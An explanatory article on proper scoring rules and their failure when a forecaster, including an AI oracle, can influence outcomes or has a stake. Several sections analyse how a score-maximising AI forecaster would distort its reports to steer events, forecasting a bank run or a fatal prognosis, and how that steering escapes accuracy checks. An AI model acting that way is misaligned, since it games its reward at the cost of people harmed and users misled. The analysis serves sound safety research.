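# Proper scoring rules when an AI forecaster can influence the outcome or has a stake in it

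## What do proper scoring rules guarantee, and on what assumptions?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A single outcome can't show whether such a forecast was right, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and a dry day. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a forecaster's numerical score from the probability it stated and what then happened. The average score over many forecasts measures how good the forecaster is. The score can also serve as a payment, which gives the forecaster a reason to state whichever probability it expects to earn the most. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

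That mathematical guarantee assumes, among other things, that the forecast does not change the event and that the forecaster has no stake in the forecast beyond its score. These assumptions are reasonable for a meteorologist, but much less so for an AI system whose forecasts people read and act on.

The theory of scoring rules began in weather forecasting. According to Border's lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to his forecasts in Western Australia in 1905; in the United States, E. B. Garriott objected to "the bewildering complication of uncertainties" and held that the public wanted unequivocal statements. Once forecasters gave probabilities, people needed a way to grade them. Brier, of the U.S. Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had argued about verification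 for more than half a century, in good part because they could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. Over the next two decades, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), researchers came to see scores mainly as a reward system for eliciting probabilities from human experts.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then −(p − y)², minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. It runs from −1, for complete confidence in the wrong answer, to 0, for complete confidence in the right one. (Many publications leave out the minus sign, so that a lower Brier score is better. Here a higher score is always better.)

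If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70%, it scores −0.09 when it rains and −0.49 when it stays dry. Weighted by its own beliefs, its expected score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. If it reports 90% instead, it scores −0.01 when it rains and −0.81 when it stays dry, so its expected score falls to 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25. The forecaster expects exaggerating to improve its score on seven days out of ten but lower its average, because the squared penalty on the other three days is so large.

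The same holds for every belief. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, its expected Brier score works out as

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The report p appears only in the second part, which is minus the squared distance between p and the forecaster's belief q. That part is zero when p = q and negative otherwise, so q is the unique best report.

Without the squaring, the score would be minus the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, and the forecaster who believes 70% would expect −0.42 from saying 70% but −0.30 from saying 100%. To maximize its expected score, it would report every belief above 50% as 100%, so a reader of its forecasts could no longer tell a belief of 55% from one of 95%.

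The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The honest report of 70% has an expected score of about −0.61, and the exaggerated report of 90% about −0.76. The two rules differ most at extreme probabilities. A forecaster that reports 100% and is wrong gets −1 under the Brier score and minus infinity under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also applies unchanged to events with many possible outcomes, which is how it entered machine learning. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models to predict text.

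### Proper and strictly proper

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecaster that reports p and believes q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. The rule is strictly proper if, also, the two sides are equal only when p = q.

If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, some dishonest forecasts can score as well in expectation as the honest one. A rule that gives every forecast the same score is proper, as Border points out, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest. Another example is a rule that gives one point when the forecast was on the right side of 50%. A forecaster that believes 70% maximizes its expected score by saying 70%, but it would do equally well with 51% or 99%. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

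A strictly proper scoring rule stays strictly proper if the designer multiplies every score by the same positive number. It also stays strictly proper if the designer adds an amount that depends only on the outcome, because the forecaster expects to receive that amount whatever it reports.

Properness concerns whether a forecaster's report matches its belief, and the belief may be badly wrong. If a forecaster believes the probability is 70% when the evidence supports 20%, reporting 70% maximises its expected score as calculated from its own belief.

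### Why predictable events score better

The first term in the formula for the expected Brier score, −q(1 − q), is an honest forecaster's expected score. It is the best attainable expected score, and it depends on how uncertain the event is.

| Probability of the event | Best expected Brier score | Best expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.33 |
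| 99% | −0.01 | −0.06 |

An honest forecaster of coin tosses will therefore score worse than an honest forecaster of sunrises. Border illustrates this with the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who can forecast days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles never changes. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores earned on different sets of events, because part of the difference will come from the events rather than the forecasters.

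Meteorologists have tried to correct for this with skill scores. A skill score takes the forecaster's average score, subtracts the score of a reference forecast (usually the long-run frequency of the event), and divides by the difference between a perfect forecast's score and the reference score. This is a sensible way to compare Seattle with Los Angeles, but Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier score, the effect is small in practice. Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting approaches zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

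For an ordinary forecaster, the link between predictability and score only complicates comparisons. The forecaster can't make tomorrow's weather easier to predict, but it can learn more about it, and the link means that learning more raises its score. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster that says 50% every morning is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies, and it averages −0.25. A forecaster that studies the pressure charts and can sort the days into those with a 90% chance of rain and those with a 10% chance averages −0.09, a gain of 0.16 a day.

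The misreport above, saying 90% while believing 70%, worsened the expected score by 0.04. With honest reporting, turning a 50% event into a 90% event improves the expected score by 0.16, four times as much. A forecaster able to do that could report fairly inaccurately and still expect a better score than if it had left the event at 50% and reported honestly.

### The shape behind every proper rule

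None of this is peculiar to the two rules in the table. Plot the best attainable expected score against the probability of the event and call the curve G. For the Brier score G(q) = q² − q, which is a bowl: zero at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. Gneiting and Raftery proved that, apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex curve of this kind, and strictly proper exactly when the curve is strictly convex. (A curve is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never runs below it, and strictly convex if the line always runs above it in between.) In the compact form that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the theorem reads

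S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) · (q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p.

The right-hand side is the height at q of the line tangent to the curve at p. The forecaster's report p determines the tangent line, and its belief q determines where the line is evaluated. A tangent to a bowl-shaped curve lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the highest tangent at q is the one that touches the curve at q, which corresponds to the honest report. In the earlier example, the Brier curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8 at p = 0.9, so the tangent's height at q = 0.7 is −0.09 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.25, as before.

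According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the computer scientist John McCarthy stated a general version of the theorem for finitely many outcomes in 1956, without a proof. Hendrickson and Buehler extended it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later completed it. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) explained his aim with the example of a client who pays a weatherman for advice. The client wants the weatherman to report his real probabilities and to make the same costly observations the client would make in his place. McCarthy's solution amounts to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather, so that the weatherman gains from good information exactly as the client would.

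By the theorem, an honest forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper rule is a strictly convex function of the probability, so some probabilities earn a higher expected score than others. This matters a great deal once the forecaster can affect events. A convex curve on the interval from 0 to 1 is highest at one of its ends, so certainty in at least one direction always scores best. A designer can tilt the curve by adding points that depend on the outcome. For example, one extra point whenever it rains changes the Brier curve from q² − q to q², so the forecaster does best when rain is certain and worst when a dry day is certain. But no such addition removes the curvature, and a designer who did remove it would lose the guarantee, because the curvature is also what makes honest reporting the best strategy.

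### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Each calculation so far fixed the belief, varied the report, worked out the score for each outcome, weighted it by that outcome's probability, and picked the report with the highest total. Every step relies on an assumption about the world that the scoring formula does not guarantee.

Someone has to observe the outcome in time to pay the forecaster. The Brier score depends on the outcome y, so it can't be computed for a question that is never resolved, or by the payment date for one that is resolved only long afterward.

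The forecaster also has to be scored whatever happens. Gneiting and Raftery define a reward for every possible event, and the expected score is a sum over all of them. If a client applied the Brier score on rainy days and gave a score of zero on dry ones, the dry-day term would drop out of the sum. A forecaster who believed rain was 70% likely would then maximise 0.7 × −(p − 1)², where p is the reported probability of rain. The best report would be 100%, as it would be for a forecaster who believed rain was 5% likely.

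Border states the usual assumption that the expert cares only about the expected score, which is stronger than the guarantee needs. For example, a forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely might have a side bet that gives it 10 points if it rains. The bet adds 7 points to its expected total whether it reports 70% or 90%, so the honest report is still better by 0.04. A stake can distort the report if the forecaster can influence the event. It can also do so through the forecaster's attitude to risk. If an extra point is worth more to the forecaster when it has little than when it has a lot, its stake in the event changes how much it values the score in each outcome. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) treats this case and shows that an expert's other stakes in an event can affect the probabilities that a scoring rule elicits. Risk attitudes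 can distort reports even without an outside stake. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy found in 1970 that a forecaster who likes risk reports very sharp probabilities under the quadratic rule (the Brier score up to scaling).

Finally, the forecast must not influence the event. McCarthy stated this in 1956 as his assumption (iv), that "neither the forecaster nor" the party who pays him "can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). Boeken and colleagues add that most of the later literature makes the same assumption, usually without saying so. The first step of the mathematics relies on it by holding the belief q fixed while the report p varies. If the report influences the event, q depends on p. The forecaster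 can then choose a report that raises the term −q(1 − q), which was the same for every report when q was fixed.

McCarthy's assumption is easy to accept for a weather bureau but harder to accept for an AI. This matters because researchers have begun to train language models on forecasting questions with proper scoring rules as the reward. It also matters for an older proposal, which Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in the early 2010s, to build very capable AI as an "oracle", a system that makes predictions about the world but does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system could be useful and still safer than one that acts. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that a proper scoring rule is a natural objective for an oracle, provided it makes sense to say that the system has beliefs for its reports to match. To show how the assumption can fail, they describe an AI that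 predicts share prices. Investors may trade because of the prediction, and the AI is then scored against the price that results from their trades.

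## What does a forecaster report when the forecast itself changes the outcome?

Social scientists worried about predictions like the share-price forecast long before AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so alter the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In the late 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that causes itself to come true, such as a rumor of insolvency that brings down a sound bank. A prediction can also make itself false. If a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

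A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. There may be no forecast that matches the probability that results from publishing it. Even if there is one, a forecaster rewarded by a proper scoring rule may do better by reporting a different forecast.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which do. They asked when a public prediction, such as a price forecast, could change the course of events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (an underdog effect).

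When a forecaster reports a probability p, the event's actual probability becomes f(p). If a report of 30% gives the event a 40% chance, then f(0.3) = 0.4, and the report was wrong. A fixed point is a report with f(p) = p, which is still correct after it has affected the event. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the event's probability.

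A graph of f shows why at least one correct forecast exists. The horizontal axis is the report and the vertical axis is the resulting probability, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The graph starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If f is continuous, the graph must touch the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to events with many possible outcomes. There is exactly one fixed point if the forecaster's influence, which is how far the event's probability moves per unit of change in the report, stays below some limit smaller than 1.

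Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast at all. Boeken and colleagues give a stylized example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large wave is above 50%, and do nothing otherwise. Distancing is certain to prevent the wave and doing nothing is certain to allow it. Every forecast above 50% therefore makes the wave's probability zero, and every other forecast makes it 100%. A forecaster paid by the Brier score still has a best report in this situation, which is exactly 50%. It scores −0.25, nobody acts, and the wave arrives with certainty. (Boeken and colleagues escape the problem by asking for separate forecasts with and without distancing, which raises difficulties of its own.)

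Some critics think such jumps are normal. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), they consider the continuous reactions assumed in the 1954 proofs socially unrealistic and conclude that the result rarely applies. Their objection seems strongest when one decision maker acts on a cutoff, as in the Covid example. When thousands of readers each have a different cutoff, their combined response can be nearly smooth even though each person's response jumps.

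A forecaster can also get around the jumps by randomizing. In the Covid example, it could toss a coin and announce either 50% or 51%. Waves would then follow half of its forecasts, and its average forecast would be 50.5%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn randomized forecasts that are calibrated in this sense however abruptly people react, provided that the tests of calibration vary continuously with the forecast. (A test that treated 50% and 51% as separate categories would expose the coin-tosser at once.)

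But Perdomo also showed that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest expected squared error of any forecasts in the comparison. For example, if an event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster reports, so that f(p) = p, every report is a fixed point. A forecaster that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated and averages −0.25 on the Brier score, the worst result possible here. One that always reports 100% is just as well calibrated and scores a perfect 0. Both reports are honest, but a forecaster that maximizes its score will choose 100% over 50%.

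### The report with the best expected score

Suppose that a company is trying to raise money and that investors read a published forecast of its success. If the forecast is 60%, the chance of success is 60%. Any other forecast pulls the chance part of the way toward itself:

f(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6),

where α is the forecaster's influence. As long as α is below 1, the only fixed point is 60%.

Research on performative prediction defines two kinds of report that might count as best here. A report is performatively stable if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are the fixed points, so the stable report here is 60%. A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted.

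When α = 0.5, a forecaster that reports 60% has an expected Brier score of −0.24. If it reports 100%, the chance of success rises to 80%, so it scores 0 with 80% probability and −1 with 20% probability, for an expected score of −0.20. The exaggerated forecast is off by 20 percentage points but has a better expected score than the honest one.

The gain comes from the first term of the previous section's formula, −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Moving the event's probability from 60% to 80% raises that term from −0.24 to −0.16, because an 80% event is easier to predict, while the inaccuracy lowers the score by only 0.04. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same distinction for machine-learning models in general. A model can reduce its expected error by learning, or fitting the world as it is, and by steering, or moving the world to a state that permits smaller errors.

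The best report depends on how much influence the forecaster has:

| Influence α | Best report | Resulting chance of success | Expected score (honest report: −0.240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | −0.239 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | −0.238 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | −0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | −0.200 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | −0.040 |

When the forecast has little influence on the outcome, the distortion and the reward for it are both small. With α = 0.2, the forecaster overstates the true chance by less than three points and gains less than 0.001, so an imperfect optimizer might never find the distortion. As α rises further, the best report climbs quickly and reaches 100% once α passes about 0.44.

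In the bottom row, the forecaster says 100% and the company succeeds 96% of the time, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would show an error of only four points. Yet the forecaster has raised the chance of success from 60% to 96%. Checking accuracy can't detect this kind of steering, because a forecaster with strong influence moves the actual probability most of the way to its forecast.

The logarithmic score distorts the report less in this example. With α = 0.5, the best report is about 82%, and the company then succeeds about 71% of the time. The forecaster doesn't report 100% because that report would score minus infinity if the company failed.

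### Why the honest report is almost never optimal

Any influence, however small, makes the honest report suboptimal. With α = 0.2, suppose a forecaster shades its report from 60% to 61%. The chance of success rises by 0.2 points, which improves the predictability term by about 0.0004. The report is now wrong by 0.8 points, which adds a squared penalty of about 0.00006. The gain from steering is roughly proportional to the size of the misreport, while the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough misreport in the right direction always improves the expected score.

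The general version follows from the theorem on convex curves, S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p). Put f(p) in place of q and look for the best report. If it lies strictly between 0 and 100%, the derivative there must be zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the error in the report. The right side is the local influence f′(p) multiplied by the ratio of the curve's slope to its curvature. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the curve is flat there. For the Brier score, the curve is flat only at its minimum, at 50%.

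Both are coincidences in a precise sense. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for any twice-differentiable strictly proper rule, if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability one no report strictly between 0 and 100% is both performatively optimal and a fixed point. They also proved that for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a world in which that fixed point is the only one, the influence is below 1, and the forecaster still does better by reporting something else.

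These theorems address whether an error exists, and the error can be tiny. They also don't settle the case in which the forecaster reports an outcome as certain and the report makes it certain. They assume the forecaster knows f, but a forecaster unsure how its readers will react can average over the reactions it considers possible, and the same analysis applies to the average.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had reached a similar conclusion for two particular maps. Under the first, which Chan calls drift, the probability moves toward the forecast, as in the funding example. Under the second, reversion, a confident forecast pushes the probability back toward 50%. For example, if a forecaster declares an election nearly won, the favorite's supporters may stay home. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the event's probability before anyone made a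 forecast. Under either map, no strictly proper rule makes that report even locally optimal unless the original probability was 0%, 50% or 100%.

A forecaster scored by the Brier rule gains by exaggerating its confidence under drift and understating it under reversion, because both make the event more predictable. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning, and readers react according to Chan's reversion map. A public forecast of 80% would lower the chance to 69%. The correct public forecast, the fixed point, is about 73%. But the forecaster gets its best expected score by saying 68%, after which the candidate wins 76% of the time. A user who knows the forecast is distorted therefore still can't correct it without knowing which way readers react.

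Chan then lets the user audit the forecaster. In the version with a closed-form solution, the forecaster expects to pay a penalty of (k/2)(r − p)², where p is the original probability, r is the report, and k measures how severe the audits are. Under drift and the Brier score, the best report exceeds p by

(2αp − α) / (k + 2 − 4α).

In the funding example with α = 0.5, audits with k = 2 lower the best report from 100% to 65%, and audits with k = 10 lower it to 61%. No finite penalty removes the distortion completely. Chan's remedy is to stop scoring accuracy and have the user pay a flat fee, so that the forecaster's only reason to report honestly is to avoid the penalty. This could work for a financial institution, since an investigator can subpoena documents that show what its analysts believed. But the auditor must be able to tell when a report differs from the original probability, and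 the user hired a forecaster because nobody else knew that probability.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in which the event depends on what a person believes rather than reports. In "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013), Hilary Greaves compares what rival theories recommend in several such cases. Oesterheld and colleagues note that some of these cases involve agents who knowingly adopt incorrect beliefs.

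### How large the error can get

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that the error of an optimal report is never larger than the influence multiplied by the size of g/g′, even when the best report is 0 or 100%. For the Brier score, the size of this ratio is the report's distance from 50%, so the error is at most half the influence, or 25 percentage points when α = 0.5. For the logarithmic score, the ratio peaks at about 0.22, so the limit is 11 points when α = 0.5. In their simulations with two outcomes, some fixed points produced errors as large as these limits allow, for influence up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the worst error shrinks, for the reason shown in the bottom row of the table.

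The logarithmic score does better when errors are measured in log-odds than it does on other measures. Log-odds capture the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which is less than one percentage point but makes the event ten times less likely. That factor of ten matters to a user planning for a rare disaster. Under the logarithmic score, log-odds errors are still high for fixed points near 0 or 100%, but they are finite. Under the Brier score, the report that scores best is often exactly 0 or 100% when the true probability is neither, which makes the log-odds error infinite.

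The bound on the distance between the report and the honest forecast is weaker. For influence below 1, it is the bound on the error divided by one minus the influence, so it grows without limit as the influence approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the only fixed point is 80%, but lower reports also come close to matching the probabilities they produce. With suitable numbers, the forecaster does best by reporting a probability near zero, and that report is almost accurate.

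To see what happens with more outcomes, they generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and searched for the best report under the Brier score in each. Fifty-two runs did not finish within two minutes. In the other 948, the distance between the report and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared errors, so overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven gives a distance of about 0.1.

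The error was correlated with influence (0.31), but more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal chances for all five outcomes (0.41). So a forecaster was more likely to distort its report when the honest forecast was already lopsided. These averages shouldn't be read as estimates for real forecasts, because few published forecasts move events as much as those studied. The trend line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted implies an average influence of about 0.56, measured in the direction in which the forecast had the most effect.

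### Scoring rules built to shrink the error

If the error depends on the ratio of slope to curvature, a designer could look for a curve on which the ratio is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues found one for events with two outcomes. Their curve is G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, where the designer chooses K. The slope is e^(Kp) and the curvature is K times as large, so the ratio is 1/K at every probability. The error is then at most α/K. For an influence of α = 0.5 and a maximum error of one percentage point, the designer needs K = 50.

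The rule is strictly proper and does what the designer wants, but it penalizes errors very unevenly. With K = 50, a given misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,200 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A client who paid an expert one cent for care near 50% would have to pay about $42 for the same care near 67%. An AI trained on this rule might become accurate at the higher probabilities but stay poor at the lower ones, where errors would hardly affect its score.

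Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every proper scoring rule with a similar guarantee has the same defect. For a given level of influence, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalty for a misreport of a fixed size grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This happens even if one considers only probabilities between 25% and 75%.

For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. With two outcomes the forecaster can only move its report up or down a single line, but with three the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a surface above it with contour lines. At any point the forecaster can shift its report sideways along a contour, where the surface is nearly level and an inaccurate report loses little score. If the true probabilities move uphill in response, the forecaster gains more than it loses. Making the surface steeper doesn't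 prevent this, because it still has contours.

For small influence, the impossibility proof rules out only errors below about 0.013 times the influence, which is far smaller than the errors in the simulations. The true minimum may be higher, but the theorem allows for a scoring rule that performs much better than the Brier score on events with three outcomes, though Oesterheld and colleagues don't provide one.

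### When several forecasts would come true

So far, the problem has been that the forecaster reports something other than the fixed point. When there are several fixed points, a forecaster that is always honest can still choose among them, and its score depends on which one it reports.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and the probability of a run is

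f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the bank will fail, the forecast matches the actual chance once readers have reacted to it. At 10%, most readers leave their money in the bank, while at 90% they rush to withdraw it and the bank probably fails.

The expected Brier scores of these honest forecasts are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. The AI has a reason to avoid 60%, since the outcome would be hard to predict, but it is indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that probably collapses. It has a reason to avoid 60% under every strictly proper rule, because G is convex and so a fixed point between two others can never have the best score of the three.

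Small details of the scoring rule determine whether the forecaster prefers 10% or 90%. Suppose the newspaper adds 0.01 to the score whenever a run occurs. A forecaster who couldn't influence the outcome would ignore the bonus, but here it makes 90% the best of the honest forecasts. The exponential rule also favors 90%, because its curve rises with the probability of the event, while the mirror image of that rule favors 10%. A designer who uses one of these rules to get an accurate forecast therefore also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, whether to reward a bank run.

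If the AI need not be honest, the plain Brier score breaks the tie in favor of the worse outcome. The AI maximizes its expected score by forecasting a run with 100% certainty. The run then happens with a probability of 94.6%, so the expected score is −0.054, which is higher than at any of the fixed points.

In medicine, a harmful forecast can look successful. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient because the prognosis is very poor, and the patient then dies, as the prognosis implied. De-Arteaga and Elmer raised this concern about machine-learning prognosis in 2022. Boeken and colleagues credit van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) with the general point that a correct forecast can be harmful.

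A hypothetical patient has a 30% chance of recovery with continued treatment and none without it, and the hospital withdraws treatment whenever the forecast chance of recovery is below 10%. Forecasts of 30% and 0% would both be correct, because treatment continues after the first and stops after the second. The 30% forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.21, while the 0% forecast has a perfect score of 0. A prognostic model that maximized its score would therefore report 0%, an accurate forecast that causes the patient's death.

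The hospital couldn't detect the mistake from its records, because every patient with a forecast of 0% died. A new model trained on the same records would learn to make the same forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare performatively stable predictions to echo chambers because the data that such a prediction generates can't be used to tell whether a different one would have been better. To find the error, the hospital would need outcomes for similar patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis.

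Oesterheld and colleagues accept that one might want more from a forecaster than a fixed point. Ideally, they write, a very capable system would not consider how to influence the world at all, or would at least choose good fixed points over bad ones. They also describe training methods that lead to a fixed point without selecting it for its score. Which fixed point the system reaches then depends on things like where training started, and it could still be the 90% forecast in the bank example or the 0% forecast in the hospital example.

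## When does a stake in the outcome distort the forecast?

Like the side bet on rain described earlier, owning shares in a company gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate the company's chance of success if the forecaster cares only about its expected total of points and its forecast doesn't affect the company.

Armantier and Treich (2010) point out in *Eliciting Beliefs* that this is true under any proper rule and for a stake of any size. The shareholder wants the company to succeed, but saying 95% instead of 60% doesn't make the shares more valuable and only worsens the shareholder's expected score.

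This argument fails if the forecaster values a point more in one outcome than in the other, as people who dislike risk may. It also fails if the forecast influences the event, even slightly, or a decision the forecaster cares about.

### How risk aversion turns the score into insurance

Suppose a client pays a homeowner to forecast whether a flood will destroy her house. She has no insurance, and a flood would cut her wealth to a quarter of what it is now. An extra dollar would be worth much more to her after a flood than it is today. A higher forecast earns her more if the flood comes and less if it doesn't, so she can overstate the danger to get more money in the outcome where she would need it more.

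To work out how far she goes, write u′₁ for the value to her of one more dollar if the event happens and u′₀ for its value if the event doesn't happen. Economists call these her marginal utilities. Under the Brier score, raising the report p by a small amount ε adds about 2(1 − p)ε to her score if the event happens and subtracts about 2pε if it doesn't. At the best report, the expected gain and the expected loss are equal:

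q × 2(1 − p) × u′₁ = (1 − q) × 2p × u′₀.

Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × u′₁/u′₀.

The forecaster's reported odds equal the odds she believes multiplied by the ratio of her marginal utilities in the two outcomes. This holds for every smooth strictly proper rule, because the rule's curvature cancels out. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, the ratio is 1 and she reports honestly, however large her stake.

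Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth. The homeowner then values a dollar four times as much after a flood, as long as the score is small compared with her wealth. If she believes the chance of a flood is 20%, her odds are 1 to 4. She multiplies them by four and reports odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Likewise, a belief of 5% becomes a report of 17%, and a belief of 1% becomes a report of almost 4%.

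The distortion goes the other way when the event is good for the forecaster. If a shareholder believes a success has a 20% chance and it would quadruple his wealth, he reports 6%. A risk-averse shareholder who can't affect the company therefore understates its chances, though suspicious readers would expect him to overstate them.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analyzed this problem in a 1988 paper and showed why paying less for the forecast doesn't solve it. For a forecaster with no stake, the best report approaches the honest one as the payments shrink toward zero, because small payments involve little risk. For the homeowner, the factor of four comes from the flood, so it remains however little the client pays. Kadane and Winkler found that a stake combined with nonlinear utility can distort the answer under scoring rules and under two other ways of eliciting probabilities, based on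 lotteries and promissory notes.

The distortion is more severe if the forecaster can also bet on the event. Suppose each dollar bet wins k dollars if the event happens and is lost otherwise. A risk-averse forecaster will raise the bet until another dollar would add as much expected utility as it takes away, which happens when

q × k × u′₁ = (1 − q) × u′₀.

Substituting this into the formula for the reported odds makes the belief q cancel out, leaving p/(1 − p) = 1/k. With an even-money bet, the forecaster may report 50% whether it believes 55% or 60%. Armantier and Treich proved that this happens throughout a range of beliefs, which starts at 50% for an even-money bet. (Outside that range, the forecaster bets nothing or as much as it can.) Within the range, the size of the bet depends on the forecaster's belief, but a client who sees only the forecast learns only the betting odds. The scoring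 rule can also distort the bet, because the score compensates for part of the risk and so, for some odds, a forecaster will accept a bet with a negative expected return.

A client who knew the forecaster's utility function and stakes could infer the belief from the report. Without that knowledge, the client couldn't tell whether a report of 50% came from the homeowner who believes 20% or from someone on a distant hill who believes 50%. According to Armantier and Treich, Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that an experimenter who doesn't observe the stakes can't elicit unbiased beliefs with methods of this kind, even if the experimenter knows the utility function and can run several experiments.

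### What people do when they have a stake

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009, with 301 current or former university students. Each participant considered 30 events involving the roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities between 3% and 90%. For each event, the participant chose one of 149 pairs of payments, which followed the Brier score plus a constant to keep the payments positive. The experimenter then picked one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone accordingly, up to about 4,000 CFA francs, or $9.

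Some participants also received a bonus of either 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. With the smaller bonus, a forecast of 25% pays 3,750 francs whether or not the event happens. The theory therefore predicts that risk-averse people will report a true probability of 25% honestly, overstate smaller probabilities and understate larger ones. With the larger bonus, which exceeds anything the scoring rule can pay, it predicts that they will understate every probability.

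Even without a bonus, participants shaded their reports toward 50%, as expected of risk-averse people. The bonuses lowered the reports for most events with probabilities above 25%, and the larger bonus generally lowered them more. But the effect was weaker than the theory predicted. For the least likely events, reports did not obviously differ between participants with and without a bonus, and under both bonuses, reports matched the true probabilities at a different point than the theory predicted.

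Other participants received 2,000 francs that they could bet on each event. A winning bet paid one group twice the amount bet and another group four times the amount. Participants who bet more on an event distorted their forecast of it more, which suggests that they were hedging (using the forecast to offset the risk of the bet). In theory, everyone who bet only part of the money should have reported 50% in the first group and 25% in the second, whatever the event's true probability. Their actual reports still rose with the true probability, but less steeply than without a bet.

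*Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) studied hedging in experiments that pay people both for playing a game and for predicting how others will play it. The researchers ran nine versions with 282 students in London and Copenhagen. Two versions used a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player had to decide whether to cooperate before knowing what the second would do. A player who cooperated could insure against the second player defecting by understating how many of the nine other people in the room would cooperate. In one version, the researchers paid 30 students for both tasks. In the other, they paid another 30 for only one task, chosen at random, so that a gain on one could not make up for a loss on the other.

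The students did not appear to hedge. When both tasks counted, those who cooperated as first player guessed on average that 6.13 of the other nine would cooperate. The average guess was 6.18 when only one task counted. Nobody mentioned hedging in a questionnaire afterward. But hedging would have helped them little in this game, and the opportunity was hard to spot.

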